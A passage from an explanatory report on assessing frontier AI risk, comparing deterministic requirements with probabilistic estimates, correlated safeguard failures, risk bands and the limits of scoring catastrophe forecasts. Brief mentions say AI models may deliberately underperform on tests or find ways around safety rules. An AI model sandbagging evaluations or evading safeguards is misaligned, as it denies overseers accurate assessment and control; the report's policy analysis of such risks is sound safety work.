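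The most ambitious equivalent is a mathematical proof. In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell, proposed a research programme called guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts: a mathematical model of the world the AI acts in, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks a proof that the AI meets the specification. For an AI that runs a power grid, the world model could be the equations for the flow of electricity, and the specification could require the voltage to stay within certain limits. The proof would be reliable only to the extent that the equations described the real grid accurately. Equations that describe everything people might do with a chatbot's answers are much harder to imagine.

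Proofs of this kind are not yet available for frontier models. In December 2025, Touzet and colleagues described deterministic guarantees for AI as "currently unavailable" and called for urgent investment in research on them. In 2026, Jackson and colleagues still described the decision logic of large language models as opaque. Engineers can use physics to predict how a pipe behaves under pressure, whereas developers train a model on data and then run experiments to find out what it does.

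### What an inspector can check

Fixed requirements are attractive mainly because somebody can check whether a developer has met them. Touzet and colleagues describe SUBSAFE, a US Navy programme set up after the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963. However well engineers have done their work, the Navy will not certify it without evidence from observations, measurements or tests that others can verify, for example that the hull has withstood a certain pressure. The Navy also does not accept probabilistic risk assessments for certification, because nobody can verify them. It lost no certified submarines in SUBSAFE's first fifty years.

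Similar checks are possible for AI. An inspector with access to Anthropic's systems could have found that its bioweapon filters were off for contractor chats without knowing the probability of a biological attack.

A fixed requirement also gives a developer fewer numbers to adjust. In the earlier invented example, a filter stopped 95 per cent of the 200 attempts a year to misuse a model, and the rest led to one attack a century. If the legal limit were one attack every 200 years, the developer could meet it by assuming 100 attempts instead of 200, and nobody could prove the assumption wrong. If the law instead required a filter that stops 99 per cent of a regulator's test attacks, the developer would have to improve the filter and could not argue that the model's profits justify a weaker one. It might still design the filter to pass the test rather than to stop real attackers, so the regulator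 would have to keep the test attacks secret and change them regularly.

Regulators sometimes choose fixed requirements because they can't determine a probability. The FAA exempts certain emergency exit and lighting equipment from its general rules on failure probabilities, since too many factors can lead to an evacuation. It requires particular design features or reliability tests instead. People who think the probability of an AI catastrophe is unknowable could cite this as a precedent. The Navy's practice supports them less, because frontier AI is new technology and, as Touzet and colleagues note, submarine engineers use probabilistic methods to assess new technology without a track record, such as lithium-ion batteries.

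Fixed requirements can also waste effort. *Draft Commission Paper on "Risk-Informed Alternatives to the Single Failure Criterion"* (2005), from the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, discusses a study of how much backup systems reduce the chance of damage to a reactor's core. The effect varied a hundredfold between systems, so removing some backups greatly increased the risk while removing others made almost no difference. Designers can't use the single failure rule to tell which backups matter most.

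### Choosing the list

Fixed requirements still require some judgement of likelihood, because somebody has to decide which accidents belong on the list. The NRC acknowledges that this choice involves "implied, but unquantified, elements of probability". Regulators also sort the listed accidents by estimated frequency and apply stricter limits to the more frequent ones. Even the FAA's rule about single failures exempts failures so physically implausible that the agency does not expect them ever to happen. AI developers make the same kind of judgement when they write thresholds for biological weapons but not for persuasion.

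Still, deciding whether an accident is credible takes much less agreement than estimating its probability. Someone who puts the chance of an AI-assisted biological attack at one in 1,000 and someone who puts it at one in five would probably both want it on the list of credible accidents. People can debate the list once, in public, instead of before every release. The objection is stronger for loss of control. Yann LeCun considers that risk negligible, whereas Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent. They would probably disagree about whether to list it.

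### When safeguards fail together

In 1961, a US bomber carrying nuclear weapons broke up over North Carolina. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) reports that one of the bombs had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one and the break-up of the aircraft disabled two more, which left only one to prevent an explosion. Multiplying four small failure probabilities together, as if the failures were independent, would have badly underestimated the danger.

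The calculation for two safeguards shows how large the error can be. Suppose that a model's training to refuse dangerous requests fails in 1 per cent of attempts, and that a separate filter also fails in 1 per cent. The chance that both fail is

P(both fail) = P(training fails) × P(filter fails, given that training has failed)

If the failures are independent, this is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01 per cent. If the filter misses every request that gets past the training, it is 1 per cent, as though the developer had no filter. Separate tests of the two safeguards would give the same results in both cases. (The joint rate could even be below 0.01 per cent if each safeguard were especially good at catching what the other misses.)

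Most real pairs of safeguards probably lie somewhere in between. A simple model that nuclear analysts use assumes that some share of each safeguard's failures, b, has a common cause that defeats both at once, and that the rest are independent. The joint failure rate is then roughly

0.01b + (0.01 × (1 − b))²

| Share of failures with a common cause | Joint failure rate | Joint failures per million attempts |
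|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 per cent | 100 |
| 1 per cent | 0.02 per cent | 200 |
| 10 per cent | 0.11 per cent | 1,100 |
| 50 per cent | 0.5 per cent | 5,000 |
| All | 1 per cent | 10,000 |

A small overlap in the causes of failure undoes most of the benefit of independence. If only one failure in ten has a common cause, joint failures are eleven times as frequent as with no overlap. Adding a third safeguard with the same weakness would reduce joint failures only from about 1,100 per million to 1,000. An unrelated safeguard that fails 20 per cent of the time would reduce them to about 220, even though it is far less reliable. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) draws a similar conclusion from a more extreme case. Ten safety techniques that each fail 10 per cent of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases if they were independent, but in 10 per cent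 of cases if they were perfectly correlated. Researchers should therefore often prefer a technique that fails for different reasons to one that fails less often.

AI safeguards may share many weaknesses because developers often build them from similar models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) considers software that AI models write, defend and test. If the same model does all three jobs, it may write a flaw into the program, fail to notice it when defending the program and never test for it. The paper also cites evidence that different models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable. If that holds for safeguards, layers of AI protection could become less independent as the models they guard become more dangerous. Attackers add to the risk because they look for a trick that defeats every layer and can reuse it once they find one.

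Developers can measure the overlap by running the same attacks against both safeguards. But showing with 95 per cent confidence that the joint failure rate is no higher than 0.01 per cent would take about 30,000 independent attacks without a joint failure, and the attacks would have to resemble those that real users try. The nuclear industry has a similar problem because common-cause failures are rare. *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* (Chatri, Azhar and colleagues, 2026) describes how organisations in several countries pool data on them.

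The FAA's way of counting failures does not require an estimate of the overlap. Applied to AI, it would treat two safeguards as one unless the developer could show that they fail independently. A developer whose refusal training and filter depended on the same model would have to assume that both fail, and show that something else, such as a check by the companies that sell synthetic DNA, would still prevent a catastrophe. Few developers could meet this standard today for every severe misuse they worry about, but an inspector could at least check whether they had tried.

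### Accidents that are not on the list

A system can pass every required test and still fail in a way that nobody tested for. According to Touzet and colleagues, the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island involved a series of equipment failures and human errors that had been hard to predict with deterministic analysis. At Fukushima in 2011, the tsunami overwhelmed backup systems that were supposed to keep the reactors protected if any one system failed. The trade publication NEI Magazine reports that engineered systems there still coped remarkably well with conditions far beyond their design. Safety margins can therefore help with events that the requirements don't cover, though at Fukushima they could not make up for losing several backups at once.

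Regulators usually close such gaps after something has gone wrong. Until 2024, US rules allowed an aircraft into service even if a hidden failure could lead to a catastrophe when one more part failed. The FAA changed this in *System Safety Assessments* (2024), after accidents and other incidents. It could not simply ban such combinations of failures, so it repaired the fixed requirement partly by making manufacturers limit the probability of these combinations.

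Learning from accidents works only if people survive to write new rules. For AI, Touzet and colleagues also doubt that anyone could write a stable list of safety requirements, partly because new versions gain abilities that their developers did not expect. Unlike a cooling pipe, a model may find a way around a safety rule. Nobody can safely stage a real loss of control to test whether the safeguards hold.

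Probabilistic assessments have the same weakness, because they leave out accidents that nobody has thought of. Analysts do consider many more accidents, and may model thousands of accident sequences in a single reactor. But the NRC uses the numerical results alongside its fixed requirements and refuses to base decisions on them alone, partly because the analysis may be incomplete.

### A combination of the two approaches

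Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines all combine deterministic and probabilistic methods. Banks, for example, rely mostly on probabilities, but regulators also make them show that they could survive a fixed scenario such as a severe recession. The paper proposes a similar combination for AI. Developers would need deterministic proof of safety against the most severe harms, and would estimate probabilities for the rest. Regulators could then compare those estimates with a level of risk that society had decided to tolerate. Most of the authors work at SaferAI, which strongly supports quantitative risk models, yet they do not want to rely on such models for the worst cases.

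They argue that some harms are so severe that their probability "*must* be zero". No regulator in their survey achieves that. An airliner that can climb after losing one engine may still crash if it loses both, which is why the FAA also limits how often catastrophic failures may occur. Disaster remains possible even after a system passes a deterministic test, because the test only shows that the system survives a particular event under stated assumptions.

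Touzet and colleagues deliberately leave several choices to policymakers, including how to balance the two methods, how much risk to tolerate and who should check the developers' work. Someone would also have to decide which harms are severe enough to require proof. That decision may require an estimate, because the same cyberattack could kill nobody or thousands of people depending on how long a hospital loses power.

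Nobody can currently supply the proofs, so a regulator who took the requirement literally would have to ban any model that might cause one of the listed harms, while waiving it would leave only probabilities for risks that the paper describes as too severe for them. The paper calls for more research but does not say which option to choose in the meantime. A footnote adds that deterministic requirements will probably become necessary at about the point where risk models become less reliable, because AI models may by then deliberately underperform in tests or score too highly for the tests to tell them apart.

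In the meantime, regulators could set fixed requirements for the parts of an AI system that people designed and can inspect. They could require developers to keep filters switched on, to restrict who can copy a model, and to build at least one safeguard that does not depend on the model it protects. Estimating how likely the model is to get past all of these measures would still require judgement.

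## The case for risk bands and order-of-magnitude estimates

An experienced assessor can rarely tell a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe from a 3 per cent chance, but may be able to tell 2 per cent from one in 100,000. People who favour risk bands want assessors to report only the differences they can distinguish. At a workshop that Jackson and colleagues held for 22 experts, participants doubted that very detailed risk models made sense with the data available, because the detail could give "a false sense of accuracy". They preferred to combine many weak sources of evidence and get at least the order of magnitude right.

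### The arithmetic of rough estimates

Risk bands usually follow a logarithmic scale, as the better-designed risk matrices do, so the steps from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 and from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 are the same size. This suits rare events, because an ordinary scale from 0 to 100 per cent puts 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million at almost the same point. A tenfold band centred on an estimate runs from the estimate divided by about 3.2 to the estimate multiplied by about 3.2, since 3.2 × 3.2 is roughly 10.

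Errors grow when an assessor multiplies rough estimates together. Suppose that a scenario has five factors, such as the number of attackers and their chance of success, and that the assessor knows each to within a factor of 3. If all five estimates are too low by the full amount, the product is too low by a factor of

3^5 = 243

If the errors are independent, some estimates will probably be too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel. On a logarithmic scale, the combined error then grows with the square root of the number of factors, and the product is within a factor of about

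3^√5 ≈ 12

If the assessor has a 90 per cent chance of being within a factor of 3 on each estimate, and the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the product has a 90 per cent chance of being within a factor of 12.

A factor of 12 in each direction spans more than two orders of magnitude, so an assessor who reported a tenfold band around the product would be right only about 56 per cent of the time. Assuming that the errors are independent is also optimistic. Jackson and colleagues note that a model which is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection, and an assessor who underrates one ability may well underrate the other. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the factor of 12 rises to about 70.

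### Toby Ord's estimates

The philosopher Toby Ord published some of the best-known rough estimates in *The Precipice* (2020). They give the chance that an existential catastrophe will kill everyone or permanently destroy humanity's potential within a hundred years.

| Cause | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| AI that does not share human values | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
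| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| All causes, including some not listed here | 1 in 6 |

Ord claims only that these figures have the right order of magnitude, and says that each could easily be three times higher or lower. For AI, that means anything from about 3 to 30 per cent. Some comparisons survive errors of this size. If Ord overestimated the risk from AI threefold and underestimated the risk from nuclear war threefold, the risk from AI would still be about eleven times as high. But similar errors could reverse the ranking of AI and engineered pandemics.

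Ord also argues that a sceptic who puts the risk from AI at 1 in 100 is not so far from someone who puts it at 1 in 10. The sceptic would move to 1 in 10 after seeing evidence that is about 11 times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Either figure would make AI a global priority.

Estimating the risk to within a factor of 3 is bold, though, for a kind of catastrophe that has never happened. Freitas Groff's range for extinction by 2070 ran from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. On a logarithmic scale, Ord's range covers only the top quarter of that, even though Ord defines catastrophe more broadly and considers a longer period.

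### Words with numerical limits

Some organisations define likelihood terms as probability bands. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, gives its authors a fixed list of these terms. Intelligence Community Directive 203 sets out a similar list for US intelligence analysts.

| IPCC term | Probability | US intelligence term | Probability |
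|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

The IPCC's ranges overlap, so an author who can't decide between 70 and 95 per cent can write "likely", which covers both. An analyst using the American ranges, which do not overlap, would have to choose.

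Both organisations also separate likelihood from confidence, meaning how good the evidence for the judgement is. Under the US directive, analysts should not put the two in the same sentence. If Anthropic had followed either practice in August, it could have kept "very low" for the risk from its eight pathways and reported its growing uncertainty separately.

Neither list works well for rare catastrophes. A US analyst would have to describe a 1 per cent chance of human extinction as "almost no chance", and has no term for anything less likely. The IPCC's "exceptionally unlikely" covers both 1 in 150 and 1 in a trillion. For a disaster that could kill billions, the difference between those two probabilities matters far more than the difference between "likely" and "very likely".

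### The PRA for AI framework

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) presents PRA for AI, a framework made up of a spreadsheet workbook and written guidance. Its scale covers lower probabilities, with tenfold likelihood bands down to 1 in 100 million. Each band has everyday examples to help assessors judge small probabilities.

| Level | Likelihood | One of the examples |
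|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 in 10 to certain | Rolling a six |
| 7 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | Seven heads in a row |
| 6 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | Three double sixes in a row |
| 5 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | A straight flush in poker |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Four of a kind in poker |
| 3 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | A royal flush in poker |
| 2 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | Twenty heads in a row |
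| 1 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | A dinosaur-killing asteroid this year |
| 0 | Less than 1 in a trillion | A perpetual motion machine |

Four of these examples are in the wrong band. The chance of seven heads in a row is 1 in 128, which belongs in level 6. The chance of three double sixes in a row is 1 in 46,656, which belongs in level 4. The straight flush and four of a kind should swap places. Readers can catch these slips in an early version of the workbook by calculating the exact odds, but they can't check this way whether an assessor has put an AI catastrophe in the right band.

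There is also a gap between levels 1 and 0. Stuart Russell wants the annual risk of losing control of AI to be no more than one in 100 million. An annual risk of one in a billion, ten times lower than his limit, would not fall in any band.

The severity bands are much wider.

| Level | Name | Deaths | Damage | One of the examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Marginal but non-trivial | 1–20 | $10–200 million | A bad multi-car crash |
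| 2 | Tragic | 20–700 | $200 million–$7 billion | A plane crash |
| 3 | Severe | 700–40,000 | $7–400 billion | The attacks of 11 September 2001 |
| 4 | Devastating | 40,000–3.5 million | $400 billion–$35 trillion | The Iraq War |
| 5 | Extreme | 3.5–500 million | $35–400 trillion | The Second World War |
| 6 | Globally catastrophic | Over 500 million | Over $400 trillion | A third world war |

(The published table has $40 billion where this one has $400 billion. That is probably a misprint, since the other limits up to level 5 value a death at $10 million.)

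The first band spans a factor of 20 and the fifth a factor of more than 140. Wisakanto and colleagues widened the bands because they expect harm from AI to cascade through society. Their scale gives a war and the end of civilisation different scores, whereas the British risk register gives its top score to anything that kills more than 1,000 people.

To use the framework, assessors go through a list of what the model can do, what it knows, what it has access to and which parts of society it could harm. For each item, they ask what could go wrong if that one aspect were as strong as it could plausibly become. They consider harm from competence, such as a well-planned cyberattack, and harm from incompetence, such as bad decisions in a nuclear power plant. They then turn the most serious possibilities into scenarios and estimate the steps. In the simplest version,

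P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

Multiplying invented values of 20, 5 and 5 per cent gives a likelihood of 1 in 2,000, which is level 5. If the scenario is a pandemic that kills 10 million people, the severity level is also 5. A table converts each pair of levels into a risk level from 0 to 9, and this pair gets a 6. If each of the three inputs could be wrong by a factor of 3 and the errors are independent, the likelihood could range from about 1 in 300 to 1 in 13,000. That range covers three likelihood levels, but the risk level would still be 6 or 7.

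Assessors have to record their assumptions, the quality of their evidence, their possible biases and how much the result would change if an important assumption were wrong. For example, if testers got past a safety filter in 30 per cent of attempts, an assessor could cite this as partial evidence for one step and explain how closely the test resembled real misuse. A reviewer then gets both the reasons that a verbal assessment would contain and a likelihood with defined limits.

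When a team does the assessment, members make their own estimates and then compare their reasons. They don't have to agree, and the final figure is the highest one that somebody can justify well. The report card, a summary for decision-makers, likewise shows the highest risk level in each group of scenarios. This prevents averaging from hiding a serious warning, but it means the report card gives a cautious estimate of the worst scenario rather than the total risk. Ten independent scenarios in one likelihood band look the same as a single scenario, though the chance that at least one happens may be a whole band higher. Readers can see the difference in a separate grid that counts the scenarios in each cell, but the grid has the usual weaknesses of a risk matrix.

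Wisakanto and colleagues accept that another team might not reproduce the same estimates, but they think a defensible order of magnitude is a better basis for decisions than calling a catastrophe "plausible".

### Dark speculation

Assessors can't put a scenario in a band before somebody has thought of it. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose that an institution invent catastrophes on a regular schedule and have insurance underwriters assess them. Writers produce a detailed story for each one. In one of the paper's examples, a terrorist makes a nerve agent with an AI model's help and spreads it through New York subway cars carrying 5,000 people. The underwriters work separately from the writers and estimate how often such an event would happen and how much damage it would do. The institution then adds their figures to those for past disasters and publishes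 the story with a summary for decision-makers.

Carpenter and colleagues calculate what an analyst who skips this exercise would miss. If λ is the number of such events expected per year, ξ the average loss from each and π the chance that the analyst would have considered the danger anyway, the analyst underestimates the annual loss on average by

(1 − π) × λ × ξ

A hypothetical catastrophe that happens once in 200 years and costs $100 billion adds $500 million to the expected annual loss. If an analyst has a 20 per cent chance of considering it, their estimate will omit $400 million of that on average.

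The formula assumes that the underwriters are right on average. If they put the catastrophe at once in 20 years, they overstate the annual loss by $4.5 billion, a far bigger error than leaving the catastrophe out. Carpenter and colleagues discuss this danger and rely on separate roles to limit it, since underwriters can be sceptical of a frightening story they did not write. In the paper's mathematical version, the underwriters' errors about frequency get smaller as the imagined disaster gets bigger. The opposite seems at least as likely, because insurers have most of their data on small disasters. The paper also warns that people who have imagined many catastrophes may become overconfident about the ones they haven't imagined.

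*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes an exercise for AI similar to one the US Treasury already runs for terrorism. Each year, the Treasury sends insurers a hypothetical attack and asks what it would cost. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware takes down a large cloud provider. All but the smallest insurers in the relevant markets have had to take part since 2017, and at least 90 per cent respond. Estimated losses in an earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, exceeded $240 billion. The whole terrorism insurance programme, which includes this exercise, costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year to run.

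The proposal would help most with estimating severity. An insurer that covers hospitals and cloud companies can work out what a week without computers would cost, whether or not AI caused it. The method is harder to apply to loss of control, because there might be no working insurance market afterwards. Carpenter and colleagues reply that people also thought terrorism was uninsurable in the autumn of 2001, and that nobody will know how widely the method applies until someone tries it.

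They also expect underwriting to calm exaggerated fears by giving less weight to the least plausible catastrophes. The terrorism exercise would not do this on its own, because insurers estimate only how much an attack would cost, not how likely it is. Adding a question about probability would raise a new difficulty because the scenarios are so specific. One specified a car bomb on a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a particular Tuesday. Such details make the losses easier to estimate, but the chance of that exact event is close to zero. A government would need to know the chance of any similar attack in any city, and someone would have to decide what counts as similar.

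### When a band is enough for a decision

A band is enough when every value in it leads to the same choice. In the earlier ransomware example, the assessor expected AI to cause between €10 million and €100 million of extra damage. A safeguard that prevents half of that damage saves between €5 million and €50 million. If the safeguard costs €3 million, it is worth buying whatever the exact damage. If it costs €20 million, the government needs a better estimate.

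In the earlier release decision, the developer broke even at a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe. The decision is harder if the assessor gives a band of 0.3 to 3 per cent, because the break-even point lies inside it. A developer who wants to maximise expected value needs the average probability across the band, which can differ from the midpoint. On a logarithmic scale the midpoint is 0.95 per cent, just under the limit. But if the true value is equally likely to lie anywhere in the band on that scale, the average is about 1.17 per cent, because the values above the midpoint are further from it than the values below. Releasing would then have a negative expected value.

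A regulator could avoid the problem by requiring the whole band to lie below the limit. Jackson and colleagues similarly suggest that enforcing a threshold may require upper-bound estimates, while a rougher or lower figure can be enough for setting priorities. Regulators could also draw the bands so that the limit falls on the edge of one, but different decisions have different limits. For example, the company that counted only its own losses broke even at about 17 per cent, which is in the middle of PRA for AI's highest likelihood band.

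Two nearly identical estimates can get different ratings if they fall on either side of a band's edge. PRA for AI gives a disaster with severity level 5 a risk level of 7 if its likelihood is 0.9 per cent and 8 if it is 1.1 per cent. No assessor can tell these likelihoods apart, and a developer that wants the lower rating has a reason to lower the estimate slightly. Moving every borderline case into the higher band only shifts the edge. A better remedy is to centre the band on the estimate. The bands in the example then become roughly 0.3 to 2.8 per cent and 0.3 to 3.5 per cent, and a reader can see that they are almost the same. However, assessors lose the standard categories that make it easy to compare many risks, and the centred band may now include the limit.

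Critics can also object that the width of a band is a guess. PRA for AI uses the same tenfold likelihood bands for every risk, partly to spare assessors the work of estimating their own uncertainty, so the width is a design choice that doesn't depend on the evidence. Fixed bands can therefore be too narrow when the evidence is poor and too wide when it is good. In the second case, rounding a skilled forecaster's estimate to a band throws away information. Assessors could at least say how sure they are that the true value lies inside the band, and report several adjacent bands when one is too narrow.

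Freitas Groff's estimates alone for human extinction would span the top four likelihood bands in PRA for AI. Anyone who accepts even the lowest estimate has a reason to study the risk. But the range lies on both sides of a 1 per cent limit, so a developer cannot use it to decide whether to release a model.

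## Can anyone check a probability of catastrophe?

If people who forecast catastrophes had track records to check, as weather forecasters do, a developer faced with estimates from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 would know which to take seriously. The Forecasting Research Institute looked for a way to judge such estimates in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters (people with exceptional records of predicting world events) and 89 experts, according to a summary that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute.

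The AI experts' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3 per cent, about eight times the superforecasters' median of 0.38 per cent. A quarter of the experts gave 12 per cent or more, and another quarter gave 0.25 per cent or less. Participants argued for months and could earn money by persuading others, but few changed their minds.

The institute could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasters, so it rewarded participants for predicting each other's forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring. In a test on the effects of Covid-19 policies, this worked about as well as ordinary scoring. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it works for extinction. The method relies on forecasters having no better way to predict each other's answers than to work out the truth. Now that the institute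 has published its medians, a participant in the next tournament could start from 3 per cent or 0.38 per cent, and the estimates might converge without any new evidence.

### Newer forecasts from experts and AI models

The institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, in which 339 experts from industry, academia and policy make monthly forecasts about AI (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Narayanan co-wrote the paper, which fits his view that forecasts of nearer events can be useful.

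In May and June 2026, the panel estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines this as a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than a tenth of humanity (over 800 million people today) within five years. The definition covers many disasters short of extinction, so comparing the panel's figures with the tournament's can't show whether experts have become more worried.

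A looser definition of catastrophe gives much higher estimates. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 and counted an outcome as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion. Assuming business as usual, the experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 above 10 per cent for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk. The panel's median for the same year was 0.3 per cent.

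In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute added forecasts made by AI models. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard updated weekly. AIRO uses four of the most capable models available. Each model searches the web, reads sources and submits probabilities with a short explanation, and AIRO publishes the median of the four forecasts.

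| Probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Expert panel, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Expert panel, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AIRO, 10 September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

For 2050, the four models' forecasts ranged from 1.5 per cent, from Claude Opus 5, to 7.5 per cent, from GPT-6 Astra.

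The institute trusts these forecasts mainly because an AI model matched superforecasters in July 2026 on ForecastBench, its test of forecasting ability. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) had warned that models can do well on such tests by copying human forecasts they find online. AIRO's four models did not simply copy the expert panel, since their median for 2050 is three times as high. But their forecasts are not independent of each other, because two of the models come from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, and all four have probably learned from much of the same writing about AI risk.

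A larger study found signs of such copying. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) prompted 241 models, without web search, for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median estimate was 10 per cent, and estimates from the middle 90 per cent of models ranged from 3.5 to 15.8 per cent. The corresponding range was 0 to 70 per cent in an earlier survey that put the same question to AI researchers. Of the models' explanations, 18 per cent mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Kauk concludes that the answers are probably not independent judgements, and that AI systems may be conveying a consensus that does not exist among people.

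Readers can check whether a set of forecasts is consistent, though consistent forecasts can still be wrong. AIRO's figure for the twelve months from September 2026 was 0.01 per cent. For the total to reach 0.47 per cent by the end of 2030, the risk has to average about 0.14 per cent a year over the remaining three years or so, fourteen times the first year's figure. That is possible if models become much more dangerous, and readers could check whether the explanations for the forecasts support such a steep rise.

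### How scoring rules work

A scoring rule grades a probability once the outcome is known. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the best-known rule in 1950 for weather forecasts. If a forecaster gives an event the probability p, the Brier penalty is

(p − y)²

where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives rain a 70 per cent chance gets a penalty of 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. The logarithmic rule instead takes the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Its penalty is −ln p if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't.

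Both rules are proper, which means that forecasters expect the lowest penalty if they report what they really believe. For the Brier rule this takes one line. A forecaster who believes the probability is q but reports p expects a penalty of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

which is smallest when p equals q. A prize for first place can undo this. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 contest, who deliberately chose answers to maximise the chance of winning instead of making each one as accurate as possible.

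Proper scoring rules are still of very little help in judging forecasts of rare events. Suppose one forecaster gives a disaster a 1 per cent chance and another gives it a one-in-a-million chance.

| Outcome | Brier penalty for 1% | Brier penalty for 1 in a million | Log penalty for 1% | Log penalty for 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disaster | 0.0001 | Almost 0 | 0.01 | 0.000001 |
| Disaster | 0.98 | 1.00 | 4.6 | 13.8 |

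One forecaster might put the chance of a disaster at 1 per cent and another might put it 10,000 times lower. If nothing happens, their penalties under the Brier rule differ by only 0.0001, whereas forecasting a single coin toss adds 0.25 to each. Even if the disaster happens, the two penalties are almost the same. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 questions as uncertain as coin tosses and 50 about events with a 5 per cent chance. A forecaster who answers every rare-event question perfectly but guesses on the rest gets an average penalty of 0.125. Another who knows nothing special about the rare events but is moderately good at the rest gets about 0.1, which is the better score.

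The logarithmic scoring rule heavily penalises low forecasts when the event happens, and the penalty for a forecast of zero is infinite. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that unsure forecasters will therefore report the higher end of their range. Strictly, a forecaster who thinks 0.001 per cent and 2 per cent are equally plausible gets the best expected score by reporting the average, about 1 per cent, which comes almost entirely from the higher value.

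### Does it take a trillion questions?

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could detect a forecaster who habitually overestimates rare risks. They imagine two forecasters answering questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always gives the true probability, and the other does too unless it is below 1 per cent, in which case they answer 1 per cent. They calculate that each forecaster would have to answer about 100 million questions under the logarithmic scoring rule, or about a trillion under the Brier rule, for the perfect forecaster to have a 95 per cent chance of getting the better average score.

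*Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* cites research in which people overestimated the probability of rare events and avoided probabilities near 0 or 1. One explanation is that an estimate near 0 can be too high by much more than it can be too low.

But the calculation assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions. Most of the difference between their scores then comes from luck, because one may get more surprising outcomes than the other. If both answer the same questions, they get identical scores on the 99 per cent of questions where the true probability is at least 1 per cent, so luck on those questions doesn't affect the difference between their scores.

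To see how much this helps, let ε be the cautious forecaster's minimum, here 0.01, and write a true probability below it as uε, with u between 0 and 1. Under the logarithmic rule, the perfect forecaster gains about ε(1 − u) when such an event doesn't happen, and loses −ln u when it does. The event happens with probability uε, so the expected gain is about

ε(1 − u + u ln u)

Averaged over all values of u, this is ε/4. Only a share ε of questions has a true probability this low, so the average lead over the whole set is ε²/4. The variance of the difference comes almost entirely from the rare events that do happen. Averaging uε(ln u)² over u also gives ε/4, and multiplying by the share ε gives a variance of ε²/4. Under the Brier rule, similar steps give an average lead of ε³/3 and a variance of ε⁴/3.

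For a 95 per cent chance of coming out ahead, the perfect forecaster's total lead has to be about 1.645 standard deviations. The number of questions needed is therefore

N ≈ 1.645² × variance of the difference / (average lead)²

| | Logarithmic rule | Brier rule |
|---|---|---|
| Average lead per question | 0.000025 | 0.00000033 |
| Variance of the difference, separate questions | 0.5 | 0.078 |
| Variance of the difference, same questions | 0.000025 | 0.0000000033 |
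| Questions needed, separate questions | 2 billion each | 2 trillion each |
| Questions needed, same questions | 108,000 | 81,000 |

For separate questions, Narayanan and Kapoor's figures are somewhat too low, because they worked only with powers of ε and used a rough variance of 0.1 for each forecaster's score under both rules. With shared questions, the number falls to roughly 100,000 under either rule. The formula assumes that luck follows a bell curve, which is a little optimistic because only four or five of the rare events would happen. Allowing for this raises the totals to about 140,000 for the logarithmic rule and 100,000 for the Brier rule.

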